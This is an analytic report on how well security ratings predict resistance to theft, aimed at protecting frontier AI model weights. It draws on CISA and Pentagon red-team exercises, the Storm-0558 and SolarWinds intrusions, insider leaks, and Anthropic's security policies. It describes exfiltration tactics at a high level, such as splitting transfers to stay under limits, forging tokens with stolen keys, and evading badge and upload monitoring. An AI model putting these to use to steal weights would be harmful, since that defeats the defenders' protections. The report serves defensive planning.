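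The team aimed to enter two sensitive business systems but entered neither. A request for a second proof of identity kept it out of one. The team had a plan for the other that CISA considered viable, but the exercise ended before the team could try it.

CISA wrote in its summary that the operator never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response, but its detailed results include reactions to three of the 13 deliberate provocations. Someone isolated a computer that was collecting account data, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four employees reported fake ransomware. The other ten provocations, which included creating new administrator accounts, drew no reaction.

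In the second exercise, described in advisory AA24-193A, a CISA team simulated a state's attack on a large federal agency in 2023 without warning the defenders. The team entered one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw. After the team reported the flaw, the agency took more than two weeks to patch it. The team couldn't cross from there into the main network because it lacked credentials, so it got in separately with a phishing email. It then took control of the whole main network, reached the agency's most sensitive servers and moved on to a computer at a partner organisation.

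Five months passed before the team told the agency's security centre about the simulated attack. The defenders had missed several chances to detect it. Security software had quarantined some of the team's tools, but staff didn't always read the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks investigating strange activity without telling the security centre. The agency would probably have received credit on a checklist for having software that detects attacks, even though nobody was reliably acting on its alerts.

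The third organisation, another infrastructure operator, did better once it knew where to look. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* reports that the team's phishing emails failed because of a security product the team didn't know the operator had. The team instead got in through a back door on a server, probably left by an outside researcher who had been testing the operator's security. The operator's security staff had warned that the server's software was outdated, but managers had accepted the risk. About two weeks after getting in, the team had taken over a domain controller.

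CISA's team had got in through a flaw that CISA considered critical, so CISA reported it to the operator's trusted agents immediately. The defenders started hunting for the team after an official notice, and over several weeks they reduced its access to four machines. The trusted agents and the team eventually agreed that the defenders should stand down so the exercise could continue. The team reached some of the sensitive business systems but found no path to the network that held the industrial control devices. Nobody knows whether the defenders would have removed the team completely, or whether they would have started hunting without the notice.

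These cases are weak evidence about maturity tiers. CISA described the first operator as "mature", but that wasn't a grade from a published scale, and the advisories include no rating for the other two organisations. Inspectors general rate the maturity of federal agencies every year, but CISA didn't name the agency it attacked, so outsiders can't compare that agency's rating with the result. If CISA published the rating with each anonymous result, researchers could start to test whether agencies at level 4 resist attack longer than agencies at level 2.

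### What held, and how much data got out

The three exercises suggest that whether an attacker controls the main network is a poor measure of whether they can reach the most valuable systems. The first operator kept its sensitive systems on separate networks and required a second proof of identity for some of them. The third kept its industrial devices on a private network. The testers did not get into those systems during the exercises. At the federal agency, CISA got into sensitive servers as well as the rest of the network, and found no noticeable extra protection around those servers.

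This supports RAND's emphasis on isolating the weights at SL3 and above. A laboratory could lose control of its email and laptops and still protect its weights, as long as an attacker can't reach the weights from those systems. But an attacker who controls an administrator's laptop can wait for the administrator to log in to the isolated system, so isolation has to cover administrators' machines too.

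Poor coverage weakened several of the organisations' controls. The first operator had smart cards for logging in, but many employees' accounts didn't require them, and the team used those accounts to spread. The federal agency had a product that blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but the team got around it, partly by using unenrolled accounts. The insurance studies of ordinary companies also suggest that how widely a control is applied matters more than whether a company has it.

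The exercises also give a rough idea of whether defenders would notice a large file leaving:

- The first operator didn't react when the team sent out 1 gigabyte of mock sensitive data.
- The federal agency's tools didn't flag 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, which a bug in the team's own software had caused.
- At the third organisation, a filter probably blocked the first attempt to send 1 gigabyte. A second attempt in smaller pieces succeeded, and the defenders cut off the computer hours later.

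If a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief copying 8 gigabytes an afternoon would need 125 afternoons, or about four months. That is less time than the team spent in the agency's network before anyone told the security centre. None of these organisations was guarding a file of that size, and a laboratory can set much stricter limits on transfers from the machines that hold one. But a limit has to apply to the total over weeks or months, because a thief can stay under any limit on a single transfer.

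### Results from the Pentagon and British banks

The Pentagon runs many more exercises than CISA publishes. Its test office, DOT&E, sends red teams into the networks of military commands during major exercises and publishes a summary every year. The summary for fiscal year 2023, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, covers nine combatant commands and four armed services. DOT&E found that the outer defences were effective at most of the organisations tested, but that red teams were generally successful once inside. It considers it highly likely that a persistent attacker will eventually get through any outer defence.

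DOT&E reports that commands almost always do better when they are tested again, but some of the improvement may come from learning how the testers work. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching an internal red team that relied on particular techniques, and a new team using different ones avoided nearly all their detection rules. An organisation that hires the same testers every year could therefore show steady progress without becoming much harder for other attackers to breach.

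The Pentagon results also bear on zero trust, which RAND's SL4 benchmark requires at CISA's highest stage. DOT&E's fiscal 2022 *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* draws on 49 assessments and finds that even limited use of zero-trust principles helps when well-trained defenders apply them. A year later, DOT&E had still not seen a complete implementation. The exercises therefore support adopting zero-trust principles, but they couldn't test the full implementation that SL4 requires.

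DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates 6 of 12 weapons and other military systems as survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The shortfalls were mainly cyber vulnerabilities. The rise from 30% to 50% could be chance, since at least 6 of 12 systems would be rated survivable about 12% of the time if the underlying rate were still 30%. The systems tested also differ from year to year.

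The Pentagon has also changed its inspections. On 1 March 2024, the headquarters that defends its networks replaced the Command Cyber Readiness Inspection (CCRI) with the Cyber Operational Readiness Assessment (CORA). Mavica (2024), writing for the headquarters, describes this as a move from a compliance mindset to one of operational readiness. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program*, a senior official said CCRI had a rigid scoring model and checklists. Officials also said it couldn't be scaled up to more than 15,000 networks and cloud environments. MeriTalk reports that CORA instead combines several risk factors, including access control, the detection of anomalies and new information about attackers.

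This judgement carries weight because the organisation has long experience of both inspections and attacks. It suggests that commanders were not getting the information they needed from a checklist score. But the reasons given concern the design and cost of the inspection, and don't include a comparison of break-ins at units with high and low scores. CORA is also an assessment, and still needs to be tested against real or simulated attacks.

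The Bank of England's CBEST scheme tests banks and other important financial firms. Specialists first study which attackers are likely to target a firm, then imitate them on its live systems under controlled conditions. The Bank publishes common findings without naming the firms. Familiar weaknesses recur, including poorly managed access rights, insecure settings and gaps in monitoring. Banks are wealthy and closely supervised, so these findings suggest that money and regulation don't guarantee basic security. The Bank summarises weaknesses but doesn't count how many firms kept the testers from their objectives, so the findings don't provide a success rate.

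### What a success or a failure proves

A successful red team exercise proves that at least one way in was open at the time, but it doesn't show how many others there are, so closing that one may do very little to keep attackers out. In the third CISA exercise, the team got in through an old back door after its phishing emails had failed, and a real attacker with more time could have tried other routes.

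A successful simulated attack is still strong evidence against a claimed security level, provided the team was no more capable than the attackers that level should stop. If a small team with an OC3 budget can take the weights, a better-funded intelligence service probably could too. But an OC3 team's failure is little evidence that an OC4 attacker would also fail.

Even against attackers of the same strength, a few failures prove surprisingly little. Suppose three independent red teams attack a system and none reaches the weights. If each had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all three would fail is (1 − *p*)^3. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest success rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level:

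*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So attackers might really succeed 63% of the time, and three failures in a row would still happen about one time in 20.

| Independent exercises, all failed | Highest success rate still within the 95% bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The 63% figure is an upper bound, and a best guess would be lower. Someone who started out thinking that every success rate was equally likely would, after three failures, give the next team a 20% chance of success. Most boards would still want a lower risk of theft for something they can't get back.

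By the same arithmetic, CISA's three takeovers in three exercises are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, even if the organisations were a random sample. They weren't, because two of them had asked for a test and CISA chose which exercises to publish, and it may have picked those with the most to teach. The published cases are probably not outliers, however, because CISA also states that gaining access to the system that manages a network's accounts is not unusual in most of its exercises, and that it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively.

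The table applies only if the exercises are independent and the system stays the same. Ten tests by one firm may all miss the same flaw because its staff use the same methods. AI agents could make it much cheaper to repeat an attack, but 29 runs of one agent would have the same blind spots. A laboratory would learn more from a few teams with different skills and starting points. It also can't simply combine tests from several years, because the system that resisted an attack in 2024 may have changed completely by 2026.

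### How hired testers differ from a state service

The simplest difference between these simulated attacks and the operations RAND describes is how long they last. Military exercises typically last one or two weeks, although DOT&E also runs longer operations because they let red teams work more stealthily and find subtler weaknesses. CISA's covert phases lasted up to five months. In RAND's categories, OC4 operations last a year and OC5 operations last several years.

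If a team had the same chance of breaking in on any given day and needed six months on average, it would succeed about 7% of the time in a two-week exercise, 39% in a three-month exercise and 86% over a full year. A laboratory that passed the two-week test could truthfully report that it had held off a capable team, but it would still probably lose its weights to the same team within a year.

A test's findings depend as much on which systems it covers. Testers need permission from each system's owner, so they often can't test suppliers or partners. CISA notes that ordinary assessments and audits rarely test attack paths between organisations, partly for legal reasons, although these paths remain valuable to advanced attackers. In 2023 the Pentagon couldn't independently test its commercial cloud providers because it had limited access to their infrastructure. Some of the networks in its fiscal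 2025 tests were off limits to cyber testing. A laboratory that rents its servers could likewise be unable to independently test the computers that hold its weights.

Testers also can't blackmail an engineer or threaten somebody's family. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing the weights through software and an independent 15% chance through an insider, the chance that at least one route works is about 19%. A perfect test of the software would measure only the 5% chance.

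Some features of an exercise make a red team look stronger than a real attacker. Trusted agents can help it past an obstacle to save time, and in the third CISA exercise the defenders stopped resisting. Other features can help the defenders by alerting them, as when CISA reported the flaw it had used. The result of an exercise therefore means little without knowing what help each side received.

People who can imitate a state attacker are also scarce. In its report for fiscal year 2023, DOT&E wrote that military red teams were short of staff and money and had lost many of their experienced operators, and that it expected rebuilding that experience to take many years. DOT&E itself has since shrunk. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO findings that the office had lost expertise in key fields and that 90 weapons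 programmes had left its oversight list, some because of cancellations or mergers.

### Testing a claim of SL3 or SL4

RAND's SL3 benchmark deals with some of these limits by giving the testers the system's design, its source code and an employee's login. A real attacker might take months to obtain these, so a short exercise that starts with them can imitate the later part of a long operation. The third CISA team, by contrast, began with no inside knowledge of the organisation's technology and had to find its own way in.

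An SL4 system has to withstand attacks by intelligence agencies, so an exercise that would satisfy SL3 isn't enough to support an SL4 claim. Testers would need to start with more than an ordinary employee's account. For example, one team might start with a data-centre technician's access and another with control of a supplier's software update. If the system held against both, the laboratory would have some evidence that it can withstand attacks by routes that states use and criminals mostly don't.

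A simulated attack should aim to steal the weights. A team that stops after taking over the main network hasn't tested the isolated machines, the limits on outgoing data or the people who watch those limits. The laboratory can test these safely by storing a dummy file of the same size behind the same protections and asking the team to get it out. The team should try both a fast transfer and one slow enough to last for months, because alarms that catch the first may miss the second.

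A result from such a test might read: "In 2026, two outside teams with employee logins and the source code each spent three months trying to remove a dummy copy. Neither succeeded, and the defenders noticed one of them after nine days. Bribery and the cloud provider's own systems were out of scope." This is much more informative than "passed red-team testing", but two failed attempts are still consistent with an attacker success rate of up to 78% (95% upper bound).

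## How highly rated organisations fared against state actors and insiders

Foreign intelligence services and trusted employees have stolen closely guarded material from organisations with strong security certifications or strict government protection. No public dataset links security tiers to such thefts, so the evidence consists of individual cases. In most of the well-documented cases, the theft succeeded because the organisation lacked an ordinary security control or had applied it only in places.

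### How cases mislead

The number of thefts the public hears about is the product of three quantities:

public thefts = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that become public

Suppose highly rated organisations face 200 state operations in a year, of which 2% succeed, while poorly rated ones face 20, of which 20% succeed. Each group then suffers four thefts. If half become public, each group has two publicly known thefts, even though an operation against a poorly rated organisation is ten times as likely to succeed.

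Outsiders don't know how many attempts there are, and failed ones rarely become public. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That figure gives some idea of the scale, but doesn't show how many operations succeeded or how well the targets were protected. Few companies disclose even as much as Anthropic did before its stock-market listing. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there.

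Whether a theft becomes public depends heavily on the thief's motive. Someone who wants to expose a government programme publishes the documents, whereas an intelligence service stays quiet so it can keep using them. Most of the detailed cases are also American, partly because US courts, inspectors and review boards publish their findings. Agencies in more secretive countries may have lost just as much.

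RAND names several organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, including Google, US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. These examples show that heavy spending isn't always enough, but not how much it helps, because the list leaves out organisations that spent heavily and weren't breached. Such cases are more useful for identifying which control failed and whether a rating would have covered it.

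### A stolen key to Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private-sector security experts.

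When somebody logs in to a cloud service, the provider's identity system issues a token that other services accept as proof of who the person is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the other services check the signature. Anyone who steals the key can make valid tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords or passing a second identity check. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for its consumer accounts.

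Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but the company replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped doing so that year, after a major outage linked to the manual process. Its system for business customers already replaced keys automatically. Nothing alerted staff that an old consumer key was still active.

Microsoft kept separate keys for consumers and businesses, so even a working consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes. But a software flaw let the business mail service accept tokens signed with either kind. This control was in place when it failed, whereas Microsoft had stopped using another control, key replacement.

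The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated anyway.

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still didn't know which was right, because it lacked the necessary logs. The group had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects the two intrusions are connected but has produced no specific evidence.

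The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or exposed the attack. Google, for example, records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can reject a correctly signed token it never issued. Google redesigned its identity system after a 2009 intrusion that investigators link to the same group. The redesign probably made Google harder to attack in this way, but outsiders don't know whether the group has tried again.

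### What the FedRAMP rating covered

FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's programme for cloud services, is relevant because RAND's SL4 benchmark includes comparable controls. The official listings complicate the claim that a service rated High lost the emails.

FedRAMP has listed Azure's commercial cloud at High since May 2019, but its listing for *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, which dates from 2014, is at Moderate. Wakeman (2024), writing for Microsoft in *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, explains that the Office 365 authorisation covers the mail service and Azure's covers the business identity service.

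The attack crossed these boundaries. The attackers used a key from the consumer system to forge tokens. The business identity system accepted the tokens, which gave access to mailboxes in the mail service. The case is therefore evidence about the identity service's High rating, but not about how well a mail service rated High would resist attack.

A laboratory could have the same problem if it built an excellent isolated store for its weights but let administrators log in through the company-wide identity system. An assessor could rate the store at SL4 without examining the identity system, and a thief who could forge logins might get past many of the store's controls.

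The Cyber Safety Review Board also found that the government requirements behind the certificate did not consistently demand sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. An assessor could therefore have correctly confirmed every required control and still missed the weaknesses that Storm-0558 used. The Board recommended re-examining older authorisations periodically and updating the list of required controls.

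The labels can be unclear. Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC* page describes the government edition as supporting FedRAMP accreditation at High, although the official listing is Moderate. According to Wakeman, Microsoft argues that customers can show compliance with High in every edition because the company runs them all under the same control framework. That may be a fair account of the controls, but showing compliance with High is not the same as being authorised at that level.

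*Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (Salmon, 2024) reports that a more restricted edition, GCC High, received its High authorisation on 26 December 2024. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP approved it with a warning to agencies, even though the programme couldn't verify its security. In an extract quoted in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026), reviewers said Microsoft had failed for years to fully explain how it protects sensitive data moving between servers. Microsoft responds that it supplied extensive documentation and that repeated exchanges are normal when assessors examine a cloud of this size.

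If the reviewers are right, a High authorisation doesn't guarantee that the assessors understood how the main protections worked. This authorisation came after the 2023 intrusion, so it can't help explain it, but it affects how far people should trust the same rating elsewhere.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a breach linked to a second state. A group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read sensitive corporate emails. The group also reached some of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft said the attackers got in through an old test account that lacked multi-factor authentication, a control it recommends to its own customers.

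### SolarWinds and the agencies' maturity ratings

The SolarWinds campaign looks like a better test of maturity ratings because one attacker reached many rated organisations by the same route. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The attackers went further into the systems of only a small share of them, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

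That same year, inspectors general rated the security programmes of 23 large civilian agencies and found seven effective, according to GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022). If the ratings predict resistance to state actors, agencies rated effective should be under-represented among the victims.

Press reports named the nine as the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, along with NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Institutes of Health. The last two belong to the transportation and health departments, so all nine fall within the 23 rated agencies. If the ratings had no connection with the intrusions, the victims would be like nine agencies drawn at random:

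| Effective agencies among the nine victims | Probability if the ratings are irrelevant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 or more | 5% |

Finding one to four effective agencies would therefore provide almost no evidence for or against the ratings, and chance alone would produce such a count 93% of the time. Only finding none would be reasonably strong evidence for the ratings, and even that could have other explanations.

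The attackers chose their targets. A foreign intelligence service has more interest in the State Department than in the National Science Foundation, whatever their ratings. Agencies that didn't use Orion couldn't be breached through its updates, while a diligent agency that installed those updates promptly would have received the malicious code sooner than a careless one.

The ratings are also too inconsistent for fine comparisons. GAO found that unclear guidance led inspectors general to apply the criteria differently, and that a rating of only "effective" or "not effective" hid differences. It recommended clearer guidance and a more precise scale. The White House budget office disagreed, partly because it wanted inspectors general to have flexibility.

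In the White House's *FISMA FY 2020 Annual Report to Congress* (2021), some small agencies received favourable assessments despite scoring below the fourth of five maturity levels, the usual mark of an effective programme, in some or all areas. The Chemical Safety Board was at the second level in all five areas, yet its assessor judged the overall design of its programme effective. The African Development Foundation was rated effective with three of its five areas at the third level.

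The report's incident counts are also weak evidence of how good an organisation's security was. The Barry Goldwater Scholarship foundation, which had two permanent employees, received the lowest rating in every area and reported no incidents. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors had an effective programme and reported 12 incidents over three years. This difference doesn't show that the foundation had better security. GAO points out that the annual report also didn't address SolarWinds.

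In the SolarWinds attack, the malicious updates passed the agencies' checks on software updates because they really did come from SolarWinds. The code then had to contact the attackers over the internet. CISA later agreed that a firewall blocking outgoing connections from the Orion server would have neutralised it, and said that it had seen this work at some organisations. This supports RAND's emphasis on isolating the weights, but it isn't proof, because the attackers also ignored most of the customers that had no such firewall.

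### Secrets lost from the inside

RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret/SCI intelligence. Three of the four cases below are among the best-known American leaks, and they came from people with access to such material. In the fourth, an engineer took AI secrets from Google.

| Person | Job | What he took | How the owner found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | Contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) | About 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's disputed estimate | Newspapers published some of them in 2013 |
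| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, including hacking tools | WikiLeaks announced it in 2017, a year after the theft |
| Jack Teixeira | IT specialist in the Air National Guard | Hundreds of pages of classified information | The material spread online and reached the press in 2023 |
| Linwei Ding | Google software engineer | Thousands of pages about AI chips and computing systems | Google noticed an upload in late 2023, about a year and a half after he began |

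Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, a job that involves moving and copying files that other people only read. Officials told Reuters in 2013 that his site in Hawaii hadn't yet installed software that the NSA used elsewhere to detect suspicious behaviour by staff.

After the leak, the NSA said administrators would have to work in pairs for sensitive tasks. In 2016 the DoD Inspector General found that the agency still hadn't fully introduced two-person controls at its data centres and machine rooms. RAND's SL5 benchmark depends on the same rule, so a laboratory would need to show that its staff follow it everywhere, even at night and during emergencies.

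The CIA case, known as Vault 7, is the clearest evidence about certification. Senator Ron Wyden published part of the agency's internal review in a letter to the director of national intelligence (Wyden, 2020). The stolen tools came from a software-development network that the CIA had certified and accredited. The reviewers accepted that the network met all the agency's requirements at the time of the theft.

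Yet staff shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools weren't separated from one another, and there were no effective controls on removable storage. The network also lacked the user monitoring that the CIA had on its main office systems, which the reviewers thought might have deterred or detected the theft. The certificate was accurate by its own standard, but that standard left out controls the CIA already used elsewhere.

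Teixeira's unit had the control but didn't use it. Members saw him looking at intelligence that had nothing to do with his job, and supervisors told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general found that some colleagues didn't report what they knew, and that a proper report would probably have ended the leak months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Ding's case is the most like a theft from an AI laboratory, although he took documents about computing infrastructure rather than model weights. Google monitored data transfers from its network and had badge scanners at its buildings, but Ding got round both controls without any advanced technique. According to prosecutors, he copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was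 in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The three government leaks came to light because somebody published the material. The CIA's reviewers concluded in Wyden's excerpt that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead, "we might still be unaware of the loss". A count of known leaks therefore can't show whether an organisation that has never detected an insider theft prevented every attempt or missed a successful one.

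These cases suggest that classified protection isn't enough on its own, but they count less strongly against SL5 as a whole, because RAND also requires strict limits on data leaving the network and forbids anyone from working on the system alone. Those rules, if followed, would have made the Vault 7 leak much harder. Classified networks can also lack basic measures. Wyden cited press reports that the intelligence community's Top Secret network still didn't use multi-factor authentication in 2020, although RAND asks for it even at SL1. Isolating the network makes stolen passwords less useful to outsiders, but it doesn't stop an insider from using a colleague's password.

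### Secrets that held for decades

The famous leaks make classified protection look worse than it is, because secrets that stay secret can't be studied. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, developed a form of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. The agency kept it secret until 1997, and academics elsewhere discovered the method independently. Thousands of people worked on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, but the British public learned little about it until the 1970s.

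A secret kept from the public can still reach a foreign state. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union during the war, yet anyone relying on newspapers in 1960 would have thought the secret was safe. The GCHQ discovery may be a better example of a well-kept secret, but outsiders can't confirm that no foreign service learned of it.

The number of people covered also counts in favour of classified protection. More than a million Americans have Top Secret clearance. If ten serious thefts by insiders became known in a decade, that would be about one per million cleared people per year. Even if 99 out of 100 thefts went undetected, the true rate would be only about one per 10,000 people per year.

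At that higher rate, a laboratory that gave 100 people access to its weights for three years would have about a 3% chance of an insider theft, and one that gave 5,000 people access would have about a 78% chance. The rate is invented, and a frontier model might attract more thieves than an average classified document. But the calculation shows why RAND limits access so strictly. An agency may not be able to restrict access this tightly for intelligence reports that thousands of analysts need to read.

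### Files too large to carry

Weights are much larger than documents and hardly anyone needs to read them, which should help defenders. RAND notes that frontier models can take up terabytes, and that most people who use the weights don't need unrestricted access to the whole file. Researchers can send a model inputs and receive its outputs through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

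The Vault 7 review offers some evidence that large amounts of data are harder to steal. The CIA stored the final versions of its tools and their source code in a folder called Gold, which took up several terabytes. The reviewers judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have it. They thought the folder's size had made it harder to export, but they also noted that it was better protected, so this one case can't separate the two effects.

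The same review shows how uncertain this protection is. The reviewers' upper estimate for the whole theft was 34 terabytes, enough to hold the weights of several large models. They couldn't narrow the range because the network had no monitoring to record what data left it.

The time needed to steal a model's weights depends as much on connection speed as on file size. The table assumes a 1,000-gigabyte model and a compressed version one-tenth as large, following RAND's advice to assume that the useful size may be that small.

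| Way out | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Portable drive, 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| Ordinary fast network, 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| RAND's SL5 limit, 50 gigabytes per month | 20 months | 2 months |

A model's terabyte size is a serious obstacle to theft only if the machines holding it tightly limit how fast data can leave. Without such a limit, an employee could copy it to a portable drive in minutes. Even under the SL5 limit, defenders would have only two months to notice a thief who compressed the model first and used the entire allowance.

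Snowden and Teixeira took documents that their systems let them open. Most laboratory staff can use weights through a narrow interface that doesn't let them open the files, so a laboratory can prevent much of this kind of theft by design. Spy agencies can't do this as easily, so a direct comparison with those leaks is too pessimistic about laboratories.

The Vault 7 theft is more relevant because prosecutors said Schulte had used administrator access to reach backup copies. The people who maintain the servers behind a narrow interface, replace broken drives and restore the model after a failure may also be able to reach the full file, so the interface still requires trust in a small group. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate route to the weights, and a forgotten backup can let an attacker bypass the main interface.

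The protection of a large file can also depend on a small secret. Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to access mailboxes around the world, and a key like that takes up a few kilobytes at most. Encryption keys are similarly small. A thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key, and transfer limits designed to catch terabytes won't detect its theft.

File size does not protect the kind of information Ding took. RAND points out that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. A laboratory might therefore keep its weights safe but still lose enough know-how to help a competitor train a similar model, though the competitor would have to pay for the computing power.

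### Why one scale fits insiders poorly

RAND places disgruntled employees in OC3 alongside criminal syndicates, and bases each feasibility score on whichever is best at that attack. The score for finding software flaws may reflect a syndicate's ability and the score for misusing a login an employee's, so no real attacker has quite the same strengths as this composite.

A bigger problem is that states recruit employees. RAND's list of ways to get the weights through people includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. In 2021 a US jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, starting with an invitation to speak at a Chinese university. GE and the FBI discovered the approach and used it to catch him. According to Constantin, Anthropic has warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure its staff after they join.

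An engineer who steals weights while acting alone is an OC3 threat, but the same engineer working for an intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. The laboratory sees the same person with the same login in both cases, so it may not know which it faces until long after the theft.

Ding's case shows that insider theft and state espionage can be hard to tell apart. Prosecutors presented evidence that he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure and had applied to a government-backed talent programme there. The jury convicted him of economic espionage, but that offence doesn't require an intelligence service to have recruited or directed the thief.

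Outside help can defeat controls that would stop a lone employee. An intelligence service can tell its recruit to stay below an alarm threshold and wait for years, or supply equipment that the recruit couldn't buy. It can also recruit a second person. If each administrator has a 1% chance of being willing to steal, and their choices are independent, the chance that both members of a pair are willing is 0.01%. But if a service that has recruited one has a 10% chance of recruiting the other, the figure rises to 0.1%.

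RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and has to work in secret. A laboratory faces a harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against it, because officials may be able to order staff to cooperate.

An assessor could test the same system twice, first against an employee acting alone and then against one with an intelligence service's money, tools and patience. A system might pass the first test and fail the second. An "SL3" rating would then be accurate for the lone employee, but a board that took it to cover all insiders would overestimate the system's protection against those backed by a state.

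## What is known about the security levels of frontier AI labs

As of December 2026, no leading AI laboratory has published an independently confirmed RAND security level for its own weights. The public evidence consists of the companies' policies, a newspaper report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and a few security incidents. Anthropic says its safeguards are not meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and no other laboratory has shown that it does better. It is less clear how well any of them would protect their weights from criminals and their own staff.

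### Which attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 covers misuse by customers and theft of the weights. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protections and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had ASL-2, according to the first edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or a handful of other groups able to build new attacks from zero-days.

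In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded from scope all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, the policy covered only insiders without even temporary access to the systems that process the weights.

RAND's SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee who already has access, such as an engineer who works every day on the machines that run the model. ASL-3 includes no commitment to stop that engineer, so a system could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

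Anthropic's controls resemble RAND's SL3 benchmark in several places. In October 2024 the company published a non-binding list of planned controls. Staff would need a colleague's approval, a stated reason and a hardware key to get temporary access to the weights, and researchers would use tools that don't expose the files. Decoys, including fake model weights, would help reveal intruders. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Such a limit could greatly slow the theft of a large file, but the effect depends on the rate allowed, which Anthropic did not give.

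### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for the most dangerous capabilities.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's plan for weight security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
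| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive |

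Anthropic writes of the recommendations in the last column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its earlier policy committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development.

This argument is partly right for theft of weights. Suppose three laboratories have equally good models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 49%. That chance falls only to 37% if one laboratory cuts its own risk to 2%, but to 6% if all three do. A thief who would accept any of the three models may also switch to a less protected laboratory, which would further reduce the benefit of acting alone.

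The argument is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a thief couldn't steal an equivalent model elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. The February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delaying development if it has a model that could transform AI research, has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic would have to judge its own lead, often with little information about what competitors have.

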